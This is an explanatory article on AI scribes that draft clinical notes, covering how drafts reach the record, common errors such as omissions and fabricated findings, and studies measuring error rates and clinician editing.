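# Who checks AI-drafted medical records when doctors lack the time, and the use of offshore reviewers

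## How an AI-drafted note reaches the medical record

An AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a clinical note from it. These products are also called ambient scribes, digital scribes and, in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), ambient voice technology. The draft becomes a signed note when a clinician approves it and it enters the patient's medical record. With dictation software, which is much older, the doctor composed the note by speaking it into a microphone, whereas an AI scribe selects and words the content from an ordinary conversation. The usual safeguard is that the clinician reads the draft and corrects it before signing.

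### What the note is for

The next doctor or nurse uses a clinical note to learn what the patient complained of, what the last clinician found and which drugs the patient takes. Insurers and billing departments use it to justify a charge. In a complaint or a lawsuit, it is often the main written evidence of what happened during the visit. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how AI scribes work, warns that errors in a draft can affect later clinical decisions, billing and liability. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, point out that taking notes also supports clinical reasoning, and they worry that leaving the notes to software may interfere with that reasoning.

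Most notes have four parts, which clinicians abbreviate as SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). A sales leaflet for an early AI scribe, Nuance's *Dragon Ambient eXperience* (2023), uses a visit for back pain as its example. The subjective part is the history, in which the patient reports pain in the small of the back, stiffness, and more pain on bending. The objective part is the examination, in which the clinician finds the muscles beside the spine in spasm, the spine itself not tender, and reflexes and sensation normal. The leaflet's conversation stops there, but the assessment might be a muscular strain with no sign of nerve damage, and the plan might be painkillers, exercises and a prompt return if a leg goes numb.

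An AI scribe works only from the sound of the visit. The patient tells the history aloud, but the clinician examines the patient largely by sight and touch and may never say the assessment aloud.

### One visit, step by step

For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) spent 16 hours observing consultations in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. Clinicians typically greeted the patient, asked permission to record, switched on the recording and then mostly left the keyboard alone. They kept the phone or computer close enough to pick up both voices.

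The microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second, storing each measurement as a number. Every later stage depends on those numbers, so in the back-pain visit, the software receives the finding that the spine is not tender only because the clinician says it aloud. A limp, a wince or an unspoken suspicion is not recorded, and only the people who were in the room can add it afterwards. Some products store the audio, Kuhn explains, while others process it in real time, which may leave no recording of the visit to go back to.

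Speech recognition software then converts the sound into a transcript. It chooses words that fit both the sound and the patterns in its training data. When people mumble, interrupt each other or talk over a noisy fan, more than one wording may fit, and "non-tender" might come out as "now tender". Anyone with the recording can check the transcript against it, though it helps to know the names of drugs. Once the recording is gone, a reader can only judge whether the transcript makes sense.

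The software also has to identify who said what. It groups stretches of speech by voice and assigns each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If the clinician asks about numbness in the legs and the software attributes those words to the patient, the note may list numbness as a symptom. Kuhn describes this kind of error, as well as cases where a family member's illness is recorded as the patient's, and observes that the result can read quite naturally. A person can usually tell who spoke by listening to the voices, but has to infer it from context when reading the transcript.

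A language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about the note's format. It condenses, reorders and rephrases the transcript. The most important errors at this stage are omissions and fabrications. An omission leaves out something clinically relevant from the visit, such as the advice to return if a leg goes numb. A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, adds something that nobody said or did.

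Checking is easiest at this stage, at least in principle, because the draft and the transcript are both text, and other software or a person who never met the patient can compare them. In source-linked review, a reader selects a sentence in the note and opens the part of the transcript or recording it came from. This works for statements in the note but not for omissions, which have no sentence to select. Comparing the draft with the transcript also won't catch transcript errors that the draft repeats.

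Some services have an outsourced reviewer correct the draft note before the clinician sees it. This is someone outside the clinic whom the clinic or the vendor pays, and an offshore reviewer is one who works in a different country from the patient. A reviewer who has the recording can catch errors of recognition, attribution and drafting but, like the software, has no access to information that nobody said aloud.

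The draft then goes to the clinician. Kuhn says the clinician should compare it with the encounter, confirm that the key information is there and attributed to the right speaker, make sure that a corrected statement appears in its final version, remove anything the visit does not support, and correct any findings or degrees of certainty that the software has distorted. The clinician is the only professional in the chain who can check the note against the whole visit, including what was not said aloud. But clinicians do this from memory, and the other patients they see can make a visit harder to remember. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British general practitioners (GPs). Of the 141 who used an AI scribe, 92 saw 26 or more patients a day.

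There is also automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Kuhn suspects fluent prose makes this worse, since readers may check a note less closely if it sounds like a clinician wrote it.

Reading a draft leaves little evidence, but software can log the edit rate, which is the share of the draft's words that the clinician changes before signing. If the clinician signs the draft unchanged, the edit rate is zero whether or not they read it. Abridge, an American vendor, says it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments, according to a KFF Health News report carried by HealthDay (2026).

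Finally, the clinician signs and files the note. If the AI scribe is part of the electronic record system, the text is already in place. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 131 of 240 current users had an integrated product of this kind. Clinicians who use a separate app copy and paste the note into the patient's record, and could choose the wrong record or miss a paragraph. Signing the note makes the clinician responsible for its content, however it was written.

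How well an auditor can check a note months later depends on which records were kept. The vendor or the health system may still have recordings, transcripts and drafts outside the medical record, and Kuhn notes that these can become relevant in litigation. If they are gone, the auditor has only the signed note and people's recollections. Even with everything preserved, the auditor needs a review standard, a rule for deciding whether a discrepancy counts as an error. For example, a neurologist and a billing clerk might well disagree about whether it matters that the back-pain note leaves out the normal reflexes.

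### How the checker changed

Long before AI, people other than the doctor helped produce medical notes. Doctors who dictated onto tape sent the recording to a medical transcriptionist, who typed it for the doctor to read and sign. The transcriptionist heard the whole dictation but not the visit. Speech-recognition software later took over much of the typing, and doctors had to correct the text themselves.

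Human scribes went further by sitting in on the visit and writing the note while the doctor attended to the patient. A scribe in the room can notice, for example, that the patient limps and ask the doctor about it. In-person scribes are recent enough that 8 of the 14 respondents to a small pilot survey, *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, had worked with them. Four of those eight preferred the AI software.

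The first AI scribes kept some human involvement. Nuance, the speech-recognition company that Microsoft bought in 2022, described the "full-service workflow" for its Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX) in a July 2023 leaflet. The software recorded the visit and drafted the note in Nuance's cloud. The draft then went through a quality review for accuracy and completeness, and only the reviewed version entered the record system for the clinician to read and sign. Nuance said the process also helped the software improve. The leaflet is marketing and gives no error rates before or after the review, but it shows that a vendor once sold a check before the clinician's own as part of the product.

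The usual description no longer includes that intermediate check. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the rollout at the large American hospital group Cleveland Clinic, defines AI scribes as tools that turn the recording into a formatted draft in the electronic record for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Clinics can still buy an outside review, but they have to arrange it themselves.

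### How many clinicians use AI scribes

Survey figures for the four countries disagree, sometimes wildly, and most describe whoever chose to answer.

Two surveys from around the start of 2026 found similar rates of AI use for documentation among US doctors. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% covers awareness or use of any AI application, so it is a poor measure of scribe use. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, surveyed 3,151 members between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 29% used AI for voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Neither category matches AI scribes exactly, since the first includes billing codes and the second may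 include plain dictation.

The gap between surveys is harder to explain in the UK. Blease and colleagues found in August 2025 that 14% of 1,003 GPs used an AI scribe. About a month later, Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs did, and that those who used one did so in 60% of their consultations on average. Use cannot plausibly have tripled in a few weeks. The two teams recruited through different online platforms, and neither drew a random sample. Derksen's respondents were younger and more often male than the GP workforce, but weighting by sex and role raised the figure only to 43%. The true figure for late 2025 probably lies between the two. Heidi, an Australian product, was the most used scribe in both surveys, though respondents to the second named 34 products in all.

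Canada has better counts, but they cover one programme rather than the whole profession. Canada Health Infoway (2026), a publicly funded body that gave primary care clinicians free one-year licences, enrolled 12,019 of them between June 2025 and February 2026. By February, more than 7,400 were using an AI scribe at least ten times a month, and the programme's monthly total had passed 1.22 million visits. If those active users accounted for nearly all the visits, each had an average of about 165 drafts a month to read. BetaKit's *How an Australian AI scribe won over Canada’s doctors* gives a national share of 46% of doctors, but takes it from a report by Heidi, which cites the Canadian Institute for Health Information.

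Estimates of AI scribe use among Australian GPs also differ. Wisbey (2025) reported that use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025 among respondents to polls by *newsGP*, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* describes a survey of 1,535 GPs in which only 18.7% said they personally used an AI scribe for consulting. The article attributes part of the difference to what people count as use.

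### The safeguard and the selling point

If the clinician misses an error in the note, few other checks exist to catch it. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the American hospital group MedStar Health who studies how people interact with technology, says in the HealthDay report that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 AI scribes are in use in England and that the medicines regulator has not classified them as medical devices. Some makers have still registered theirs in the lowest device class.

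Vendors promote these products as a way to save time. The DAX leaflet advertised a 50% cut in documentation time. In Heidi's *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (2026), the company's chief medical officer says that clinicians who finish their documentation before leaving the clinic get their evenings back. Independent studies have measured smaller savings. The largest study that Kuhn summarises followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres and found that AI scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. For a clinician who sees 20 patients in those hours, that is 48 seconds per patient. This saving already accounts for any time the clinicians spent reading the drafts, so one more minute of checking per note would more than cancel it.

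Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California who corrects his AI scribe's notes, told KFF Health News that he fears management will count on the expected time savings and schedule more patients. Kaiser says it does not require its clinicians to use AI, but clinicians who choose to use it can face the same problem. A clinic that adopts an AI scribe to reduce its clinicians' paperwork relies on those same clinicians to check the notes. If they lack the time, the notes go unchecked unless someone else reviews them.

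## The errors a checker has to find

The errors a checker can find in a draft note depend as much on what they can compare it with as on how carefully they read. Someone who has only the draft can check it for contradictions and for conflicts with general medical knowledge. The clinician can also compare it with their memory of the visit, and anyone with the transcript or recording can compare it with what people said. Each of these comparisons exposes errors that the others miss.

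### Errors that show in the note itself

Some mistakes are so absurd that anyone who reads them will notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe drafts from their cardiology clinic in Amsterdam. The stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient "reports no fun". After a patient talked about having cancer, another draft advised continuing chemotherapy, which cardiologists do not prescribe.

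Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes and found similar oddities (*One note in three*, 2026). One draft listed a body temperature of 13.7°C. Another gave the patient's name, which was inaudible on the recording, as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug.

A reader can also notice contradictions within a draft. In one of the test visits, the clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still), then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Two of the three products recorded the splint as applied. In some drafts the plan section contradicted this, so a reader would know that something was wrong, but not which device the patient went home with. In a draft without that contradiction, a reader would see nothing wrong.

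Someone has to read every line to find even the silly errors. Meijer and de Jong say that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. They found this habit unsafe with AI drafts, because doctors don't expect the kind of mistakes these drafts contain and so read past them.

A checker who also opens the patient's existing record can catch a few more errors. In one of Fox's drafts, the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Nifedipine looks unremarkable in a medication list unless the reader knows the patient has never taken it.

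### Errors that someone who was there would notice

Two of the products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The draft still had a physical examination section describing the rash. The clinician would know at once that this was false, but the next doctor would assume a colleague had seen the rash. The researchers counted 42 such findings from 10 consultations, or about 13 distinct errors after removing duplicates.

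AI scribes also record plans as completed actions. One draft recorded a heart tracing (ECG) as performed in clinic that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. Fox and colleagues confirmed 46 findings like these and graded 44 as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect a patient's treatment or safety.

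In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, describes an error from her own practice. A patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the software inferred that she was vegetarian, which Andrews knew was wrong.

Checking the transcript would also have exposed the error in several of these cases, but a transcript leaves out anything that nobody said aloud. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation in which giving the software video as well as sound eliminated almost all omissions from medication histories, presumably because patients showed things they did not name.

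Clinicians checking a record from memory are probably best at catching errors that contradict the gist of a visit. A clinician who has seen two dozen patients that day will still know which visits were phone calls, but may not remember whether a symptom began in March or May.

### Errors that need the transcript or the recording

The most dangerous errors often look like ordinary details. Fox and colleagues, who had the transcripts, give several examples. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the draft said "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Both are normal instructions for paracetamol. Elsewhere, a patient recalled a result of about 7.7% on HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar, and the draft gave 7.0%. Drafts also attributed a grandmother's cancer to the mother and replaced Cetraben, a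 skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Doctors use both for itchy skin, so the swap would not look odd.

Sometimes the transcript itself is wrong. Andrews points out that "do" and "don't" sound very similar. If the speech recognition confuses them, the draft and the transcript will match, and only a person who listens to the audio will notice the error.

A reviewer cannot correct some errors from the audio alone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the draft recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A reviewer who listened to the recording could tell that it did not support the allergy, but someone would still have to ask the patient again.

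The checker also has to listen to the recording before the system deletes it, which at Meijer and de Jong's hospital happens a week after it produces the note.

### Why omissions escape readers

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the text around them still reads coherently. In Fox's test, one draft's plan left out the clinician's advice that the patient stay off work until a problem was sorted out. A plan like that still looks complete, so a reader would notice the omission only if they already knew about the advice.

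A few omissions are visible in the draft itself. One of the three products repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. In one case, the draft kept the advice for gastroenteritis but gave no diagnosis, so an attentive reader could see that the advice lacked a reason. An empty allergy field is also visible. In both cases, the reader still needs the clinician or the transcript to supply the missing information.

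Finding most omissions therefore takes someone who remembers the visit or has the transcript. A checker using the transcript has to pick out each fact that matters and then look for it in the draft. This takes longer than checking the sentences already there, and it requires deciding what a note of this kind should contain. Software that checks notes is also much worse at finding missing facts than invented ones.

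Omissions are common, at least in audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues compared several published audits of this kind, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. A clinic whose checkers only look for mistakes in what the draft says may be looking for a minority of the errors.

### A test of three products

Fox and colleagues tested three AI scribes, which they call Scribes A, B and C, on 142 consultations, none of them live care. In 57, real British clinicians had talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of these they planted details that AI scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A worked from transcripts and produced each note in two formats, while Scribes B and C worked from replayed audio. Together they produced 565 drafts. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

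A language model, Claude Opus 5, then searched every draft twelve times, with eleven searches each for one particular kind of error and one for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, compared each proposed error with the full draft and transcript, under instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This panel confirmed 618 findings, but many describe the same mistake, and one grouping reduces them to about 265 distinct errors.

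Of the 565 drafts, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one confirmed error, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. Errors about allergies and medication were the most common, followed by invented names and sexes. The test products also sometimes made up the date of the visit. A product connected to the patient's record would normally have these details. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the share of drafts with errors to 24.8%. Using that figure as an estimate for connected products assumes that the record would have prevented all of those errors and caused no new ones.

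The rate also depends on the mix of visits. It was 43.4% for the British consultations with actors and below 20% for the scripts that the researchers wrote, so the traps they planted in those scripts did not inflate the total. The three products' rates ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them because the products received the visits in different ways.

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing what it had decided. The first, the study's lead author, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings. The second, who had no other part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 proposed errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real. The panel may have been so strict that it rejected real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever had been flagged, since they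 turned down only one of the 46 items they saw. Fox and colleagues concede that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

The authors ran the study at their company, Composo, which sells evaluation tools. They say they used none of its commercial products in the measurements, and they have published the findings, the prompts and the code. Even so, their business benefits when buyers decide that AI scribes need independent evaluation. They withheld the drafts because of the products' terms of service, so outsiders can check the method but not the individual products' results.

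### The same drafts under a different review standard

The most useful part of the study for interpreting an error rate is an experiment on the review standard. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the drafts again, along with the 1,295 errors proposed for them. This time they told it to accept a proposed error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The drafts, transcripts, model and settings stayed the same.

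| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Drafts with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of accepted errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. Swapping one model for the other under the strict instruction doubled the share of drafts with an error. Nobody can say which row is correct, since no independent list of the true errors exists, but the rows suit different purposes. A safety committee that wants errors nobody could excuse would use the strict instruction. A clinic that wants to know how often its clinicians will have to correct something would use the last row, where almost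 every draft needed a change, though that row rests on a single model's judgement.

A strict standard also hides some kinds of error more than others. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, because a number either matches the transcript or doesn't. It confirmed 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions, since a reviewer can nearly always argue that a note did not need a particular fact. The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the draft, which explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined. A doctor who finds the allergy field blank might still count that as an omission, even if the history mentions the allergy three paragraphs earlier.

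This largely explains why omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed findings, far below their share in the audits by human reviewers.

### Ontario's twenty approved products

Ontario's government ran a smaller test and then gave its results little weight. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes what the assessors found in the notes from the 20 products the agency later approved.

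All 20 products made at least one kind of mistake. Nine added fabricated details, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or the phrase "no masses found". Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. These figures count products, not notes, and two test recordings per product are too few to estimate what share of notes name the wrong drug.

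Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring (about 4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum accuracy score, so a vendor could have received zero and still reached the pass mark of 371. The test may also have made the products look better than they were. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. The auditors point out that a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

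Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, answered that medical practitioners will always review the notes, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The auditors had found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes.

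A spokesperson for Ontario's health minister told Giancola and Vescera, in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, that about 5,000 physicians in the province use an AI scribe and that the government knows of no reports of harm to patients. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because someone can report such harm only after noticing the error and connecting it with what happened to the patient. A missing sentence about a patient's mental health is easy to overlook.

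### Are human notes any better?

Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes, but neither Fox's study nor the Ontario test included human notes for comparison. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five acted primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a clinician or an AI had written each note, scored the notes on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

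The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a visit about acute low back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. Background noise and face masks widened the gap. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

The clinicians in the study, like the software, wrote their notes from recordings rather than at the end of a busy clinic. Nobody edited the AI drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that the comparison leaves out the note that would enter the record after a clinician had corrected it. The study shows how much work the software leaves for the clinician, but not how good the signed notes are.

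*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small evaluation from an outpatient service, got the opposite result with a similar scale. It compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' own. They scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Still, a note can score higher overall on such a scale by being thorough and well organised, even if it contains more errors.

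*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian comparison of six products, likewise rated all of them good to excellent but still found persistent omissions. Raters may not agree on such scores. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes, on the scale that Reddy's team later modified, had almost no correlation (0.07).

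### Why published rates disagree

Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries written by language models range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study these summaries. Some of that spread comes from real differences between products and visits, but much of it comes from differences in how people count hallucinations.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors label 12,999 sentences from notes that language models wrote under 18 different set-ups. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the note sentences. The omission rate was 3.45%, which Fox and colleagues explain is a share of the transcript sentences. All the authors listed Tortus AI, a London company, as their affiliation on an early version of the paper, and Fox and colleagues class the study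 as vendor-affiliated.

The 1.47% rate can't be compared directly with Fox's 31.3% because the units differ. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower the share of affected notes. At the omission rate, a 100-sentence conversation would lose three or four sentences on average. Kuhn cites two more figures, also in different units. In one study, 70% of drafts had at least one error, and in another, products left out or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical facts.

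Results can be closer when studies use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found a confirmed omission in 15.4% of drafts, and physicians in a UC Davis pilot who judged their own AI drafts reported an omission in 18%. Their methods were so different that the similarity may be due to chance.

The definition of an error also matters, as two vendors' own research shows. Fox and colleagues describe a team that cut the rate of flagged content on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by no longer counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported. Another vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. Either the software raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors, which should worry anyone who relies on clinicians to catch them. Adding more clinicians may not settle the question, since ten clinicians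 in a related study agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were real.

### What to ask about a quoted error rate

NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. Fox and colleagues note that NHS England sets no standard for producing that rate, so buyers have to find out for themselves what a supplier's figure means.

A buyer should first ask whether the percentage refers to notes, sentences, clinical facts or errors. The buyer also needs the review standard, preferably the written instructions the reviewers followed, and examples of discrepancies they chose not to count. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that advertised a 90.2% rate for capturing information but counted a missing fact as a defect only if it was major or critical. That rule may be sensible, but a buyer cannot infer it from the percentage.

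The error rate also depends on what the reviewers looked for and what material they had. Reviewers who read the notes without the transcripts will miss most omissions, and those who have transcripts but no audio will miss mistakes in the speech recognition. Fox and colleagues did not search for errors in drug terminology and clinical codes, or for stigmatising language, so their 31.3% includes no dedicated count of either.

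The vendor should say which visits it used, when it ran the test and whether anyone had edited the notes beforehand. An error rate from quiet, scripted conversations in standard English is of little use to a clinic with noisy rooms and many interpreters. Vendors also update their products continually, and Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three they tested. If the vendor claims to match or beat human notes, the same reviewers should have judged both kinds by the same standard. In one vendor's study that did this, reviewers found fabrications in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' figure suggests that the reviewers defined fabrication broadly.

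Buyers can also test products on their own visits. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model use to review their 565 drafts, and anyone can reuse their method. It sends complete transcripts and notes to two AI companies, so a clinic would need data-protection agreements before trying it on real patients. A sample of 115 drafts would be too small to distinguish two products whose true error rates differ by ten percentage points. At that size, the estimated share of drafts containing an error had a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%.

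## What clinicians do with drafts before signing

An error in a draft does little harm if the clinician corrects it before signing. Several studies have recorded in detail what clinicians change in their AI drafts. It is much harder to tell whether they catch the errors that matter, because an error that everyone overlooks doesn't show up in the editing data.

### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis health system, most of them in family or internal medicine, tried an AI scribe. They produced 7,545 notes with it, between 10 and 809 each. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes how the physicians assessed a sample of their own drafts.

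The researchers asked each physician to assess ten drafts on each of two days, using a form that typically took 38 seconds. Physicians recorded any omissions, fabrications, statements from the visit that the software had misreported or attributed to the wrong person, and bias that might lead to unfair treatment of some patients. They rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm), assuming nobody corrected it. Most physicians assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, despite repeated reminders, so the results cover 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total.

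| Kind of error | Drafts containing it | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Statement misreported or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. Another listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Fabrications were less common than omissions, but physicians were about twice as likely to rate them as serious.

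The 5.3% rate of serious errors depends on how individual physicians rated severity. Physicians gave 36 errors a 3, which does not count as serious, including a false statement that a patient was on methadone. They also judged the drafts from memory and could report only the errors they noticed. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of speech recognition in clinical documentation, describes independent evaluations that found more errors than users had perceived. The true rate at Davis may therefore be higher.

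The scribe's vendor separately calculated how much of each note the physicians had changed, but because of technical problems, note-level figures exist for only 960 notes. The median edit rate was 9.0%, and the middle half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The vendor calculates the edit rate by dividing the number of words the physician inserted, replaced or deleted by the length of the final note. A physician who adds a long paragraph to an accurate draft therefore gets a high edit rate.

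### Unedited does not mean unread

The physicians reported no risks in 242 of the 356 assessed drafts (68%). If they had edited only to remove risks, about two thirds of the notes would have gone through unchanged, but only 14.9% did. They must therefore have edited many drafts in which they had reported no risk.

The clearest example is the ear, nose and throat surgeons, who gave full marks to all 26 drafts they assessed but had a median edit rate of 34.4%, nearly four times the overall figure. The edit rate comes from 21 notes that may not be among those 26, so the surgeons did not necessarily rewrite drafts they had given full marks. Still, their edit rate is probably not a good measure of the software's errors.

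Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, cites the low median and the unedited notes as evidence that doctors become less vigilant. Bala writes for an outsourcing company that sells billing services to medical practices. The Davis data cannot support so strong a conclusion, but they are not reassuring either, because an edit rate of zero does not show whether the physician read the draft.

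In a sample of 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained a serious error. At that rate, roughly 400 of all 7,545 drafts would have contained one, though sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 620. If serious errors were spread evenly across edited and unedited drafts, 14.9% of the 400, or about 60, would have gone into the record unedited.

The errors were probably not spread evenly between edited and unedited drafts. A physician who notices the aspirin instruction will delete it, which moves the draft into the edited group. If physicians caught every serious error, none of the unedited drafts would contain one. But errors may be more common in drafts from long, complicated visits, and a physician running late after such a visit may be the most likely to sign without changes. The physicians who edited least could also have had the worst drafts, for instance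 because their rooms were noisy.

The number of serious errors that reached the record could also be higher than 60. A physician might correct the spelling of a drug but leave the aspirin instruction in place, and the signed note would still count as edited. The Davis physicians assessed drafts rather than signed notes, so nobody knows how many of the serious errors in the 19 affected drafts would have survived normal review.

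### What a computer log could add

Electronic record systems keep audit logs of who opened which document and when. A clinic could use them to measure the time between opening a draft and signing it, if its system records both events. A clinician who regularly signs two-page notes after five seconds is clearly not reading them. A long interval does not prove that the clinician read the draft, because they may have been on the phone with it open on the screen. Taylor's team did not report the time between opening and signing.

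*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to track 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The logs record when someone chooses to use a draft, but not how carefully anyone read it first.

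About 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use an AI scribe, but no technical mechanism there confirms that a physician has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The auditors in Ontario found the same gap there. A mandatory tick box would record the physician's claim to have read the note, but a physician could tick it without reading the note.

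### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine compared drafts from two AI scribes with the notes that clinicians finally filed. They took 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and divided the changes into 713 units of one or more neighbouring sentences. A unit could fall into several categories. Tests, procedures and orders featured most often, in 40.0% of units, while symptoms featured in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were much less common.

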